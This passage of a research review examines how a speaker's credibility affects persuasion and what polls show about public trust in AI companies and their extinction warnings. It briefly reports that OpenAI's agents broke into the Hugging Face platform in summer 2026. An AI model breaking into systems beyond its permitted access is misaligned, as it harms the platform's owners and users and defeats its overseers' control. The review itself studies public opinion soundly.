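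The Republican's quotation added almost nothing among participants as a whole, but among careful readers it raised rejection of the rumour from 60 to 69 per cent. It was the strongest correction for both Democrats and Republicans, so participants weren't just following their own side. The evidence that it worked better than the other corrections is not strong. If it had no advantage, a gap as large as its lead over the non-partisan correction would still occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time, and a gap as large as its lead over the Democrat's about 15 per cent of the time. A week later, people who had read the Republican's correction were no more likely to reject the rumour than people who had read nothing, though they were still more likely to reject it than those who had read only the rumour.

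The last column matters more for reassurances than for warnings. Careful readers who saw a Democrat defend a Democratic reform supported it less than any other group did, and the gap between the Democrat and the Republican in this column is unlikely to be due to chance. An AI company that rebuts a false story about its own model is in the same position as Blumenauer. Even if people accept the correction, hearing the company defend its product may make them like it less.

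Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, studied the same question in science rather than health care. Their Monkey Cage article, *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018), describes two online experiments, a pilot with 970 people and a larger study with 1,338. Participants read an article in which a Republican politician called climate science unsettled and demands for regulation "alarmist". One group read only that article, while the others also read a correction stating the scientific consensus, attributed to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

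The scientists' correction had a moderate effect. Republicans and independents responded most to the Republican's correction. Their response was strongest on how serious climate change is, where the Republican's correction moved opinion by up to 15 per cent more than the scientists' did. Democrats also agreed with the science more after hearing it from a Republican than from a Democrat.

Benegal and Scruggs suggest that the Republican persuades because he risks something by taking his position. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his party's primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change. In UConn's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, they add that such a statement is also more surprising. The experiment can't separate these explanations from each other or from a third, that Republican readers trust a fellow Republican. The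 Democrats' reaction suggests that shared loyalty is not the only explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of risk from that of surprise.

The heads of the leading AI laboratories startled people in 2023 by signing a statement about extinction, but after three years of similar statements, another one would surprise nobody, even if it hurt the company. AI executives have therefore lost most of their advantage as messengers if the effect in these experiments came mainly from surprise. If it came mainly from speaking against one's own interests, their warnings could stay persuasive for as long as they hurt the company.

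*The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) describes a survey experiment on correcting misperceptions about the threats from COVID-19 and climate change and the effectiveness of vaccines. Corrections that cited a scientific consensus never worked better than ordinary ones, and partisan messages also had limited effects. An unlikely messenger can help, but the advantage is probably modest and depends on the issue.

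### "You do it too" between states

Speakers gain credibility when they argue against their own interest, because listeners can't find a selfish motive, but those who have done what they condemn give their opponents an easy reply. In May 2021, Belarus forced a passenger plane to land in Minsk and arrested a dissident on board. When the United States and the European Union condemned this, Russia's foreign ministry answered that in 2013 the United States had forced down the plane of Bolivia's president while looking for the intelligence leaker Edward Snowden. This kind of reply is known as tu quoque, and journalists call it whataboutism when governments use it.

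In August and September 2021, researchers tested how counter-accusations against the United States affect its own public, using a sample of 2,452 American adults. Participants read two invented news stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, a foreign government held refugees in overcrowded camps where guards assaulted them. The culprit was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random. In both stories the United States condemned the conduct and promised to punish it. The accused government then made no comment, denied the charge or accused the United States of double standards.

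The counter-accusation came in three versions. Some participants read about unrelated American misconduct, the torture of terrorism suspects. Others read about similar but old misconduct, such as American meddling in foreign elections between 1946 and 1959 or the internment of Japanese Americans. A third group read about similar and recent misconduct, such as the treatment of migrants at the Mexican border. In every version, independent fact-checkers had confirmed the accusation.

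| Counter-accusation | Fall in approval of the American criticism | Fall in support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | 18 points | 10 points |
| Similar but old | 13 points | 9 points |
| Unrelated | 7 points | No clear effect |

These declines are measured against the version in which the accused government made no comment. The pattern matches two of Aikin's conditions for a fair charge of hypocrisy, which are similar circumstances and recent conduct.

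The researchers had expected a reply from a friendly country to do more damage than one from a hostile country, but the source made little difference. Approval of the criticism fell by 21 points when Russia replied and by 22 when Germany did. The results for Turkey were less consistent, perhaps because participants already knew about its part in the Syrian refugee crisis. The reply stated a fact about the United States that fact-checkers had confirmed, so participants didn't have to trust Russia to believe it. Doubts about critics' motives would likewise do little to protect an AI company from this kind of reply. David Sacks has political reasons to attack Anthropic, but anybody can verify that Anthropic builds what it warns about.

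Participants also said whether the American criticism reflected a genuine commitment to democracy or human rights, whether the United States was the best country to police such conduct, and whether the two countries were morally equivalent. Doubt about the commitment accounted for about 32 per cent of the lost approval, doubt about America's right to police for 12 per cent, and belief that the countries were morally equivalent for 5 per cent. These estimates rest on strong assumptions about which opinion caused which, so the exact shares are unreliable. Still, they suggest the reply worked mainly by making the criticism look insincere.

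The main questions were about the criticism and the punishment, not about whether the foreign government had done wrong. A participant could believe the accusations about the camps and still think that the United States was in no position to make them. If AI is similar, the reply "then why are you building it?" will weaken support for the companies' proposals more than it weakens belief in the danger. It would damage the legitimacy of their warnings even if people still believed them.

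### Which answers help

That survey did not include an American reply to the counter-accusation. In January 2022 the researchers tested replies in a second experiment with 3,200 adults. Some participants read that the State Department had dismissed the counter-accusation as a distraction. Others read a defence of American conduct, and others read an admission followed by a claim that the United States had done better since.

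No response helped in the election story, including the defence that American interference had promoted and protected democracy. In the refugee story, dismissal also failed, but pointing to the 3.3 million refugees the United States had resettled since 1975 reduced the loss of approval by 8 points, and admitting the charge reduced it by 11.

The researchers think Americans may be more open to their government's defence on human rights than on national security. But the government's response also differed between the two stories. In the election story, it admitted fault by saying it had reviewed its policies and was now committed to American values. In the refugee story, it had investigated the complaints and taken measures to improve conditions. Participants may have been responding to what it had done about the problem, as readers did when the climate researcher insulated his house.

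The failed defence in the election story closely resembles the AI companies' argument for racing, which amounts to saying that they do the same thing as their rivals for better reasons. Americans did not accept that defence from their own government. They might be more lenient toward a company that can point to rivals who will not stop, since the United States was under no comparable pressure to fund foreign candidates.

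Answering an accusation also means repeating it, and repetition may make a claim seem truer because it feels familiar. Berinsky tested this in a second experiment with 1,000 people. After reading the death panel rumour, some participants had to identify who had said lines such as one about pulling "the plug on Grandma". Going over the rumour again seemed to strengthen belief in it, though the evidence fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. When the story included a correction, the extra repetition had no detectable effect. Repeating a charge of hypocrisy probably does a company little harm if it answers the charge properly, but could make matters worse if it only dismisses it.

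A survey measures the damage from one reply, but a government or a company may face the same accusation for years. In *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, a 2009 article on American power, Martha Finnemore argued that hypocrisy gradually weakens a powerful state's legitimacy. Coercing everyone takes a lot of resources, so a dominant state needs other countries to accept its leadership willingly. They accept it partly because the state stands for principles they share. If it keeps breaking those principles, they cooperate less readily and question its motives more.

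Finnemore accepts some hypocrisy from a great power, because its ideals and interests will sometimes clash and rigid consistency can do harm of its own. Other states tolerate a fair amount of hypocrisy from a leader whose ideals they share. AI companies have less room for it. OpenAI and Anthropic can set their own rules but can't impose them on rivals, so they depend on governments to accept them as suitable advisers on how to regulate the industry. Finnemore's argument is theoretical and doesn't show how quickly they would lose that acceptance.

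### Labels that make a speaker less persuasive

An opponent can also attack a speaker's credibility without pointing to any inconsistency, by telling listeners that the speaker is biased against them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this tactic with ChatGPT, a large language model (LLM), as the speaker.

The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages about one such belief with ChatGPT, which was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without making up evidence.

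Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank waiting screen. A second quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to correct them. A third quarter read that ChatGPT had learned from material slanted towards the party they opposed. The rest read the same message and details about Altman. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photograph of him with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true statements and genuine photographs, so Altman's record provided evidence of bias in both directions.

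Participants who read no warning lowered their agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop was 0.93 points among those who had read that ChatGPT leaned towards the other party, and 0.86 among those who had also read about Altman. The warning that included Altman reduced the persuasive effect by 28 per cent (plausible range 16 to 40 per cent). The share of people who completely gave up their original belief fell from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent.

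The general warning about bias, about as vague as a typical chatbot disclaimer, made no difference. Participants discounted ChatGPT only when they were told which way it supposedly leaned. Adding details about Altman made the message only slightly more effective, and that difference could easily be chance.

Participants who read about Altman wrote longer messages and argued more, and were not noticeably more dismissive, so the label did not make them stop listening. Hovland and Weiss's students thought an article less fair when it carried a distrusted name, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants seem to have looked for faults in the chatbot's arguments. The label's effect was much the same for both parties and for strong and weak partisans. Participants who had read about Altman also trusted chatbots slightly less in general and were less willing to see politicians use AI to gather information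 on policy.

Participants could examine ChatGPT's reasons about tax cuts or rent control for themselves, yet the label reduced its effect by more than a quarter. Critics who describe an AI company as biased in a particular direction can therefore expect to weaken even its arguments that anyone could check, though most of the effect remained in this experiment.

The 28 per cent figure should not be applied to AI executives. The speaker was ChatGPT, which had no salary, shares or conduct that people could compare with its advice. The label was an accusation of loyalty to a political party, not of hypocrisy or greed. Most people in the control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, so the label had room to lower its standing, whereas many people have already made up their minds about Altman. The experiment also covered only one short conversation about economics, and nobody knows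 whether the label would still matter after months of use.

Making a body of research seem political may do similar harm. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* describes an experiment on statements of the scientific consensus on climate change. Party identity limited the statements' effect only among well-informed Republicans, but making the science seem political weakened their effect on nearly all partisans. If people come to see the danger of AI as one company's or party's cause, scientists with no connection to either could also lose influence.

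### A field test on local politicians

In these survey experiments, participants read invented or edited messages and reported their opinions immediately. Pereira, Giger and colleagues (2025), in *Encouraging politicians to act on climate*, tested messengers on politicians who did not know they were in an experiment. In spring 2021 Oxford Net Zero, a research programme at the University of Oxford, invited local officials in France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, Britain and the United States to an online seminar on cutting emissions. It sent 21,932 emails, and 5,298 officials opened them.

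Officials received invitations from either a local councillor or a climate scientist who had helped write a report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. Both senders were British men of the same ethnicity and similar age. Pereira and colleagues expected officials to respond better to a fellow politician, but European officials were 2.3 percentage points more likely to click on a link in the invitation when it came from the scientist.

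American officials were 4.2 points less likely to click when the scientist wrote to them, though that gap could be chance. Among those who had run for office as Republicans, the gap was 14.7 points. That is harder to dismiss as chance, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of part of the sample. Pereira and colleagues attribute the result to the politicisation of climate science in the United States, but they can't rule out that some Americans disliked advice from a foreign expert.

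Nineteen days later, a follow-up email asked officials to join a campaign for cities that pledge to reach net zero emissions. The original invitation had received somewhat more attention in Europe when it came from the scientist, but its sender made no difference to officials' interest in the pledges. A cold email is a weak intervention, and clicking a link is very different from voting on a policy, so the experiment doesn't prove that messengers are unimportant in politics. It does suggest that they have less influence than surveys indicate.

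Some of the invitations to American officials also included an estimate of how many people in their county supported climate policies. The estimate did not raise officials' interest on average, but it made their interest follow local opinion more closely. For every five extra points of local support for regulating carbon dioxide, their chance of clicking rose by about ten points compared with officials who had not seen the figures. An official who knows what voters want may have less need to decide how far to trust the sender. If officials treat AI the same way, the public's view of the danger could influence them more than any executive's.

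### Does an AI warning count as a statement against interest?

Every unlikely messenger who succeeded in these experiments had an interest that listeners could identify at once. Criminals want lenient courts, and Republicans in 2010 wanted Obama's reform to fail. People disagree about what an AI company wants its audience to believe about the dangers of AI. A listener who thinks that warnings frighten off customers and invite regulation will hear Amodei as arguing against his own interest, like Napolitano asking for stricter courts, and so has a reason to give the warnings extra weight. A listener who thinks that they advertise the product or burden smaller rivals has no such reason, because Amodei will seem to be serving his own interest, like Napolitano asking for lenient courts.

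A company can't prove that its warnings hurt it by saying so, because a company that profited from them would say the same. It would do better to make statements that everyone agrees are against its interest, such as a report that its own model deceived customers. The most persuasive warnings might come from people outside the companies who have opposed regulation. If Sacks said that a particular model was too dangerous to release, few people would suspect him of trying to help Anthropic.

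For reassurances, the equivalent of the Republican senator is a critic of the industry. A campaigner who has spent years attacking a company would surprise people if she tested its model and found no serious fault. She would also risk annoying her supporters, as Inglis did. Her finding could still be wrong, and she might lack the access to test the model properly, but nobody could attribute it to a wish to sell the product.

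## What polls show about trust in AI companies and belief in their warnings

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and most also share those leaders' worry that AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 74 per cent of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none at all and 29 per cent who had "not so much". Another 21 per cent had some trust and 3 per cent had a lot. The poll also found that 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Asked about regulation, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed.

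Since 74 per cent of Americans distrust the leaders and 73 per cent worry about human survival, at least 47 per cent must do both. This limits how much distrust can have reduced belief in the danger. Even if everyone outside the distrustful group were worried, 64 per cent of the people in it would be too.

The totals do not show whether distrust affects concern. If 70 per cent of distrustful people were concerned, 82 per cent of the rest would have to be concerned to produce the total of 73 per cent, and distrust would be associated with less concern. If 75 per cent of distrustful people were concerned, the figure for the rest would be only 67 per cent, and distrust would be associated with more concern.

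People who worry about AI don't necessarily share the worries that AI companies describe. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Amodei's example of a swarm of misbehaving agents fits the less common concern.

### Do people think the warnings are sincere?

In a Public First poll of 2,064 American adults, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe what they say, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products appear more powerful or important, and about a quarter chose neither answer. The poll was conducted online for the news site Politico between 13 and 15 September, starting the day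 after Amodei's essay on slowing down and five days after Coxon's resignation.

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded that the public is by and large "buying what AI leaders are saying" and that the sceptics are a loud minority. The answers don't fully support this. A person can think that Amodei is sincere and also wrong. And 26 per cent probably underestimates how many people suspect self-interest, because neither answer fits someone who thinks that the leaders believe their warnings and also profit from them, or that they want rules that would hurt their rivals.

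In one poll, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of extinction. Of all respondents, 17 per cent answered "almost certain", 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. Another 22 per cent thought the risk was very small or that there was none. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) gave the exact total, while the Express Tribune and Landymore reported it as "about two-thirds".

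The reports also differ on what these people believe, which matters more than a difference of three or four percentage points. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented a risk rating as fear, although people can call a risk moderate without fearing it. Talking Points Memo took the 17 per cent to think that "our demise" is almost certain, whereas Landymore described them as almost certain that AI *could* wipe everyone out. Many people might agree that AI could do this and still expect that it won't. It is safest to report only that 63 per cent rated the risk as moderate or higher. The figure was 70 per cent among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 per cent among Trump voters, a small gap given that Trump has dismissed the fears.

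### Proposals and reassurances

People seem much more suspicious when companies go from describing a danger to proposing rules about it. For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June about the regulations that AI companies have proposed. Only 9 per cent thought the proposals were primarily designed to protect the public, while 43 per cent thought they were primarily designed to benefit the companies. Another 15 per cent saw both motives equally, and 33 per cent weren't sure. The answer that 43 per cent chose included the explanation that the companies shape rules "in ways that favor established players and block competition", which may have suggested regulatory capture to people who had never thought of it.

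The two polls were taken three months apart and asked different questions, so the difference between their results is not meaningful. Both results are compatible with Karpf's position that an executive can sincerely warn about AI's dangers and still be the wrong person to write the rules.

Few people are willing to rely on a company's word that a model is safe. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, 30 per cent chose the American government, 14 per cent chose Anthropic and 56 per cent said they didn't know enough about the situation. On safety disputes in general, 49 per cent wanted the government to have the final say and 15 per cent wanted the companies to have it. The most popular remedies reduce the need for trust. Requiring companies to publish their safety test results had 89 per cent support, as did having independent evaluators review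 the most powerful systems before release.

Surveys paid for by organisations with opposite interests both ranked companies below government and independent experts. Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution, compared with 20 per cent for the federal government and 43 per cent for independent experts. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the advocacy group behind the 2023 letter that asked for a pause, asked who should determine the development of expert-level and superhuman AI. Technology companies came fourth for both, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

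The Future of Life Institute's similar ranking is a better reason to accept the survey's result than Anthropic's candour in reporting it. Anthropic gains no obvious commercial advantage from publicizing distrust of companies like itself, but it cited the survey alongside its own proposals for mandatory independent testing, which the results seem to support.

Distrust looks milder in questions that don't ask about leaders or decisions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), cites a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In that survey, 42 per cent thought AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they do. Verasight also asked whether whole industries do more harm than good. For AI companies, 37 per cent said more harm and 27 per cent said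 more good, which is close to the result for oil and gas companies (40 and 25 per cent) and much better than that for social media companies (51 and 16 per cent).

People attribute both selfish and beneficial motives to AI companies. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,064 people from 13 to 15 May. Large majorities thought that AI companies encourage the use of AI to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies also do so to advance science and medicine and to make tasks easier. Two-thirds thought that government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately, so people may turn to the government without having much confidence in it.

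Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. The question covers businesses in general, including supermarkets and insurers as well as OpenAI, so the result is weak evidence about trust in the firms that issue the warnings.

### How wording changes the answers

Polls on AI and human extinction produce figures from 27 to 85 per cent, depending on the question. The lowest is from Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, which reports a survey that asked registered voters whether extinction was likely. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports the oldest poll, in which the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

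| Source | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Concerned about AI that humans can no longer control or shut down | 85% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
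| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Adults | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 59% |
| Jain, May and June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

One person could give nearly all of these answers without contradicting themselves. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent would probably be concerned, might call the risk moderate and would want governments to reduce it, but wouldn't call extinction likely. The 27 per cent and 73 per cent results may therefore be compatible.

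Poll results depend on the answers offered as well as the question. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34 per cent expected more good. Gallup offered a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 per cent chose it, while 39 per cent chose more harm and 9 per cent more good.

Support for a halt also varies with the alternatives offered, so polls can be cited both for and against the claim that the public wants a pause. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause development because AI is "good enough", while 31 per cent wanted to continue for its benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that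 Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Just under two-thirds of the Future of Life Institute's respondents supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe.

Results are steadier on whether AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held that view in February. YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in a poll of 9 to 11 May. In October, after the companies' September warnings, an Associated Press-NORC poll found 64 per cent, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The AP-NORC poll also found that about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The questions aren't identical, and Pew let people say they weren't sure, which 16 per cent did. Still, most people already wanted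 a slowdown before the executives called for one, and there is no sign in these polls that the call made many more people want one.

### What people say without prompting

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) asked 1,087 adults open questions between 23 March and 3 April, recorded their spoken answers and sorted the transcripts into categories. This let people give reasons the pollster had not thought of, which multiple-choice polls do not allow.

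One question quoted Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, as saying that AI is a fundamental risk to civilisation and far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, and continued, "Do you trust Elon Musk to manage the risks posed by AI?" The warnings made an impression on many respondents, but a majority didn't trust Musk to manage the risks. Several brought up the contradiction of warning about AI while building it, which the question hadn't mentioned. A sizeable minority thought his intelligence and record made him better placed than most people to manage the risks.

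These answers show that the charge of hypocrisy occurs to ordinary people without critics raising it. They don't show how common it is, since "several" could be a small share of 1,087. Musk is also an unusual case, because Slingshot found that people's feelings about Grok depended more on what they already thought of him than on the product. Its report places the Musk question after one about Grok producing sexualised images of women and children. If respondents heard the questions in that order, the incident may have lowered their trust in him.

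Another question quoted an unnamed AI executive's warning on *60 Minutes* that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within five years. Fear was the most common response, and 48 per cent expressed fear or firm opposition to AI replacing jobs. Slingshot's summary mentions calls for regulation and some resignation, but no widespread suspicion that the executive was advertising. However, respondents were asked how the forecast made them feel about AI, which invited them to take the forecast as given.

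Slingshot also told respondents that Anthropic had refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and that the Department of War had then blacklisted the company and signed a deal with OpenAI. It then asked what they thought about AI in war. Many talked about Anthropic instead, and Slingshot reported praise from both parties. Some thought the blacklisting proved that the company was right. A 27-year-old man from Ohio said that "OpenAI are traitors to humanity and Anthropic should get a medal." A 79-year-old woman from Kansas said that the company's ethics made her more interested in using Claude.

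Respondents gave Anthropic credit for refusing a powerful customer, as the theory of costly signals predicts. But the question contrasted Anthropic's refusal of mass surveillance with a rival's contract, which made it easy to pick a side. Slingshot says that the praise crossed party lines, but all three admirers it quotes in its summary are Democrats. Most respondents knew too little about the companies to tell them apart, so the refusal may have impressed few people until the pollster described it.

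People tended to oppose AI in warfare when the subject came up in general terms. But when they heard the military's account of using AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, more people supported the practice than opposed it. Public approval of Anthropic's refusal might weaken if the military described what it wanted to use Claude for.

### Experiments on AI warnings

Researchers have mostly varied the content of AI warnings rather than the speaker. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, covering six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, and the researchers used these choices to rank the messages. They wanted to know which messages would make people most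 likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Jobs was the top-ranked theme, followed by children, whose three messages also had the most consistent scores. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate rapid growth and take less interest in dangers unconnected to their own lives.

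A message can rank last even if people believe it. Someone who found all 18 messages convincing would still have had to choose a least compelling one in every question. The test is better evidence that fear of extinction doesn't move people to act, and Jain's survey of voters supports that. In the survey, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25 per cent thought so but didn't put AI among their two most important issues. So only about one in thirteen of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, hardly more than the 6 per cent among all voters. An AI executive who warns of extinction might therefore be believed and still have little political influence, even if nobody thought him a hypocrite.

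Some critics accuse the industry of talking about extinction to distract people from the harm that AI already does. Huber, writing for the University of Zurich, reports that Fabrizio Gilardi and Emma Hoes tested this effect and found that people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained concerned about its present harms. This suggests that such a distraction is unlikely to work, though companies may still hope it will.

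No published experiment appears to have given people the same warning about AI catastrophe from an AI company and from an independent source. The closest experiment concerns AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) divided 2,142 Americans into a control group and four groups that each read a short text. The text described either AI's benefits for the environment or its energy use, and came from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from -100 to 100.

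The negative text lowered the average rating by 28 points when it came from the scientist and by 30 when it came from the journalist. Of the outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, including support for regulation, only the preference for an AI-enabled fridge differed by messenger. With so many comparisons, that difference could easily be chance. But neither a scientist nor a journalist makes money from AI, so the experiment can't show how people treat a speaker who does.

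Other studies varied the speaker and the message together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read either a neutral news article or a passage by the AI scientist Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, or the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. Each author made a different argument, so a difference between the groups could come from either the author or the argument. The same problem affects *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, which compared people's views before and after they saw items such as a video of Elon Musk's warnings or a news report on Stephen Hawking's.

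Verasight kept the message constant in one experiment, though it concerned a policy instead of a danger. Respondents read about a bill that would require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public fund. Support was 64 per cent among the 841 people told that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and 69 per cent among the 849 told only that "a Senator" had. By a rough calculation, this five-point gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is also small compared with the difference in support between popular and unpopular policies, which is consistent with the modest effects of political messengers on opinions about health care and climate change.

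Rethink Priorities asked people who disagreed with the 2023 statement on extinction to explain why. The most common reason, given by 36 per cent, was that other problems mattered more. Some 23 per cent said AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 22 per cent said it wasn't a threat yet. Fewer thought that humans would stay in control or stressed the benefits of AI. Distrust of the people who had signed the statement wasn't among the recurring themes. This is some evidence that people rarely reject the warning because of who gives it. But the statement names no signatories, and respondents may not have known that chief executives had signed it. The answers also date from 2023, before most of the conduct that critics now hold against the companies.

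### Why people might distrust the company and believe the warning

A poll taken at one moment can show whether distrust of AI companies and worry about AI go together, but not whether distrust lowers belief in the companies' warnings. The same limit applies to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to model trust in AI companies and perceived risk as separate predictors of support for slowing or banning AI.

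Distrust of AI companies and fear of AI may have the same source. A 75-year-old woman from New Jersey told Slingshot that AI companies put profit first, so they might cut corners on safety. To someone who expects harm because she distrusts the companies, a company that warns about AI and keeps building it has confirmed the warning. The majorities in the CBS poll who thought that AI companies want more power could reason the same way, as could many of the people who told Quinnipiac that they mainly fear humans misusing AI.

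The same news can also make people think less of an AI company and worry more about its technology. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which gave people a reason to do both. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to warnings about rogue AI agents. Coxon's resignation could have had the same two effects.

Or people may have formed their fears without much help from AI executives, in which case the executives' credibility would hardly affect those fears. The Future of Life Institute found that Americans get information about AI mainly from sources such as social media, traditional news and science communicators. Ron Theusch, a truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll, mentioned *The Terminator*. But the news often quotes AI executives, so few people's opinions can be wholly independent of what they say.

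Finally, distrust may reduce belief, but by too little to show in the poll totals. Concern might have reached 80 per cent if an equally well-informed speaker with no money at stake had given the same warnings. Only an experiment could measure the difference.

Polls of particular groups give some support to the idea that distrust and fear of AI go together. According to Gallup, the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 per cent in a year, while the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36 to 47 per cent. Anthropic found that the 6 per cent of Americans who use AI every day both at work and at home trust AI companies more than other people do and worry less about every harm its survey listed. But heavy users tend to adopt new technology early, and their enthusiasm could explain both attitudes.

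Verasight's results point the other way. Adults under 30 were the most likely to think the companies' proposed rules serve the companies, at 53 per cent against 39 per cent of people aged 65 and over. Yet only 34 per cent of the younger group were very concerned about AI escaping human control, against 56 per cent of the older group. The first gap is partly because older people more often said they weren't sure about the companies' motives. The second is a difference in how strongly people were concerned, since about 85 per cent of each group were at least somewhat concerned.

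Opinion over time is harder to reconcile with a large effect of hypocrisy on belief. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that since 2023 concern has risen from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 per cent. During that time, the companies released increasingly powerful models while their leaders warned about them. If many people had taken this conduct as proof that the danger was invented, concern should have fallen unless something else pushed it up, as AI's rapid progress may have done.

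## The companies' record: warnings, conduct and motives

Most people who answer polls about AI companies have to guess at the companies' motives from headlines. There is also documentary evidence, including safety policies, a share prospectus, positions on particular bills and things the companies' leaders wrote before they had products to sell. Critics mainly allege that the companies issue warnings to sell AI, to distract people from the harm it already does, or to obtain rules that hold back competitors. Each motive would lead a company to behave differently, so the same record can support one accusation and undermine another.

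### Fear as advertising

The computer scientist Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the warnings "doom trolling". He imagines Ford publishing a glossy report announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He sees no difference between this imagined report and one Anthropic published in June 2026 about AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. He argues that if the companies believe what they say, they must stop at once and use everything they have to stop the others, and that if they don't, they are spreading anxiety among millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

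The companies' warnings would work as advertising even if they were sincere. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, a bleak message is a poor way to win over consumers but a good way to raise money, because it suggests that only a few companies can build something so powerful safely. In The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, describes the talk of a slowdown as "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm the public backlash against AI. These suspicions are in tension, since one is about exciting investors and the other about calming the public.

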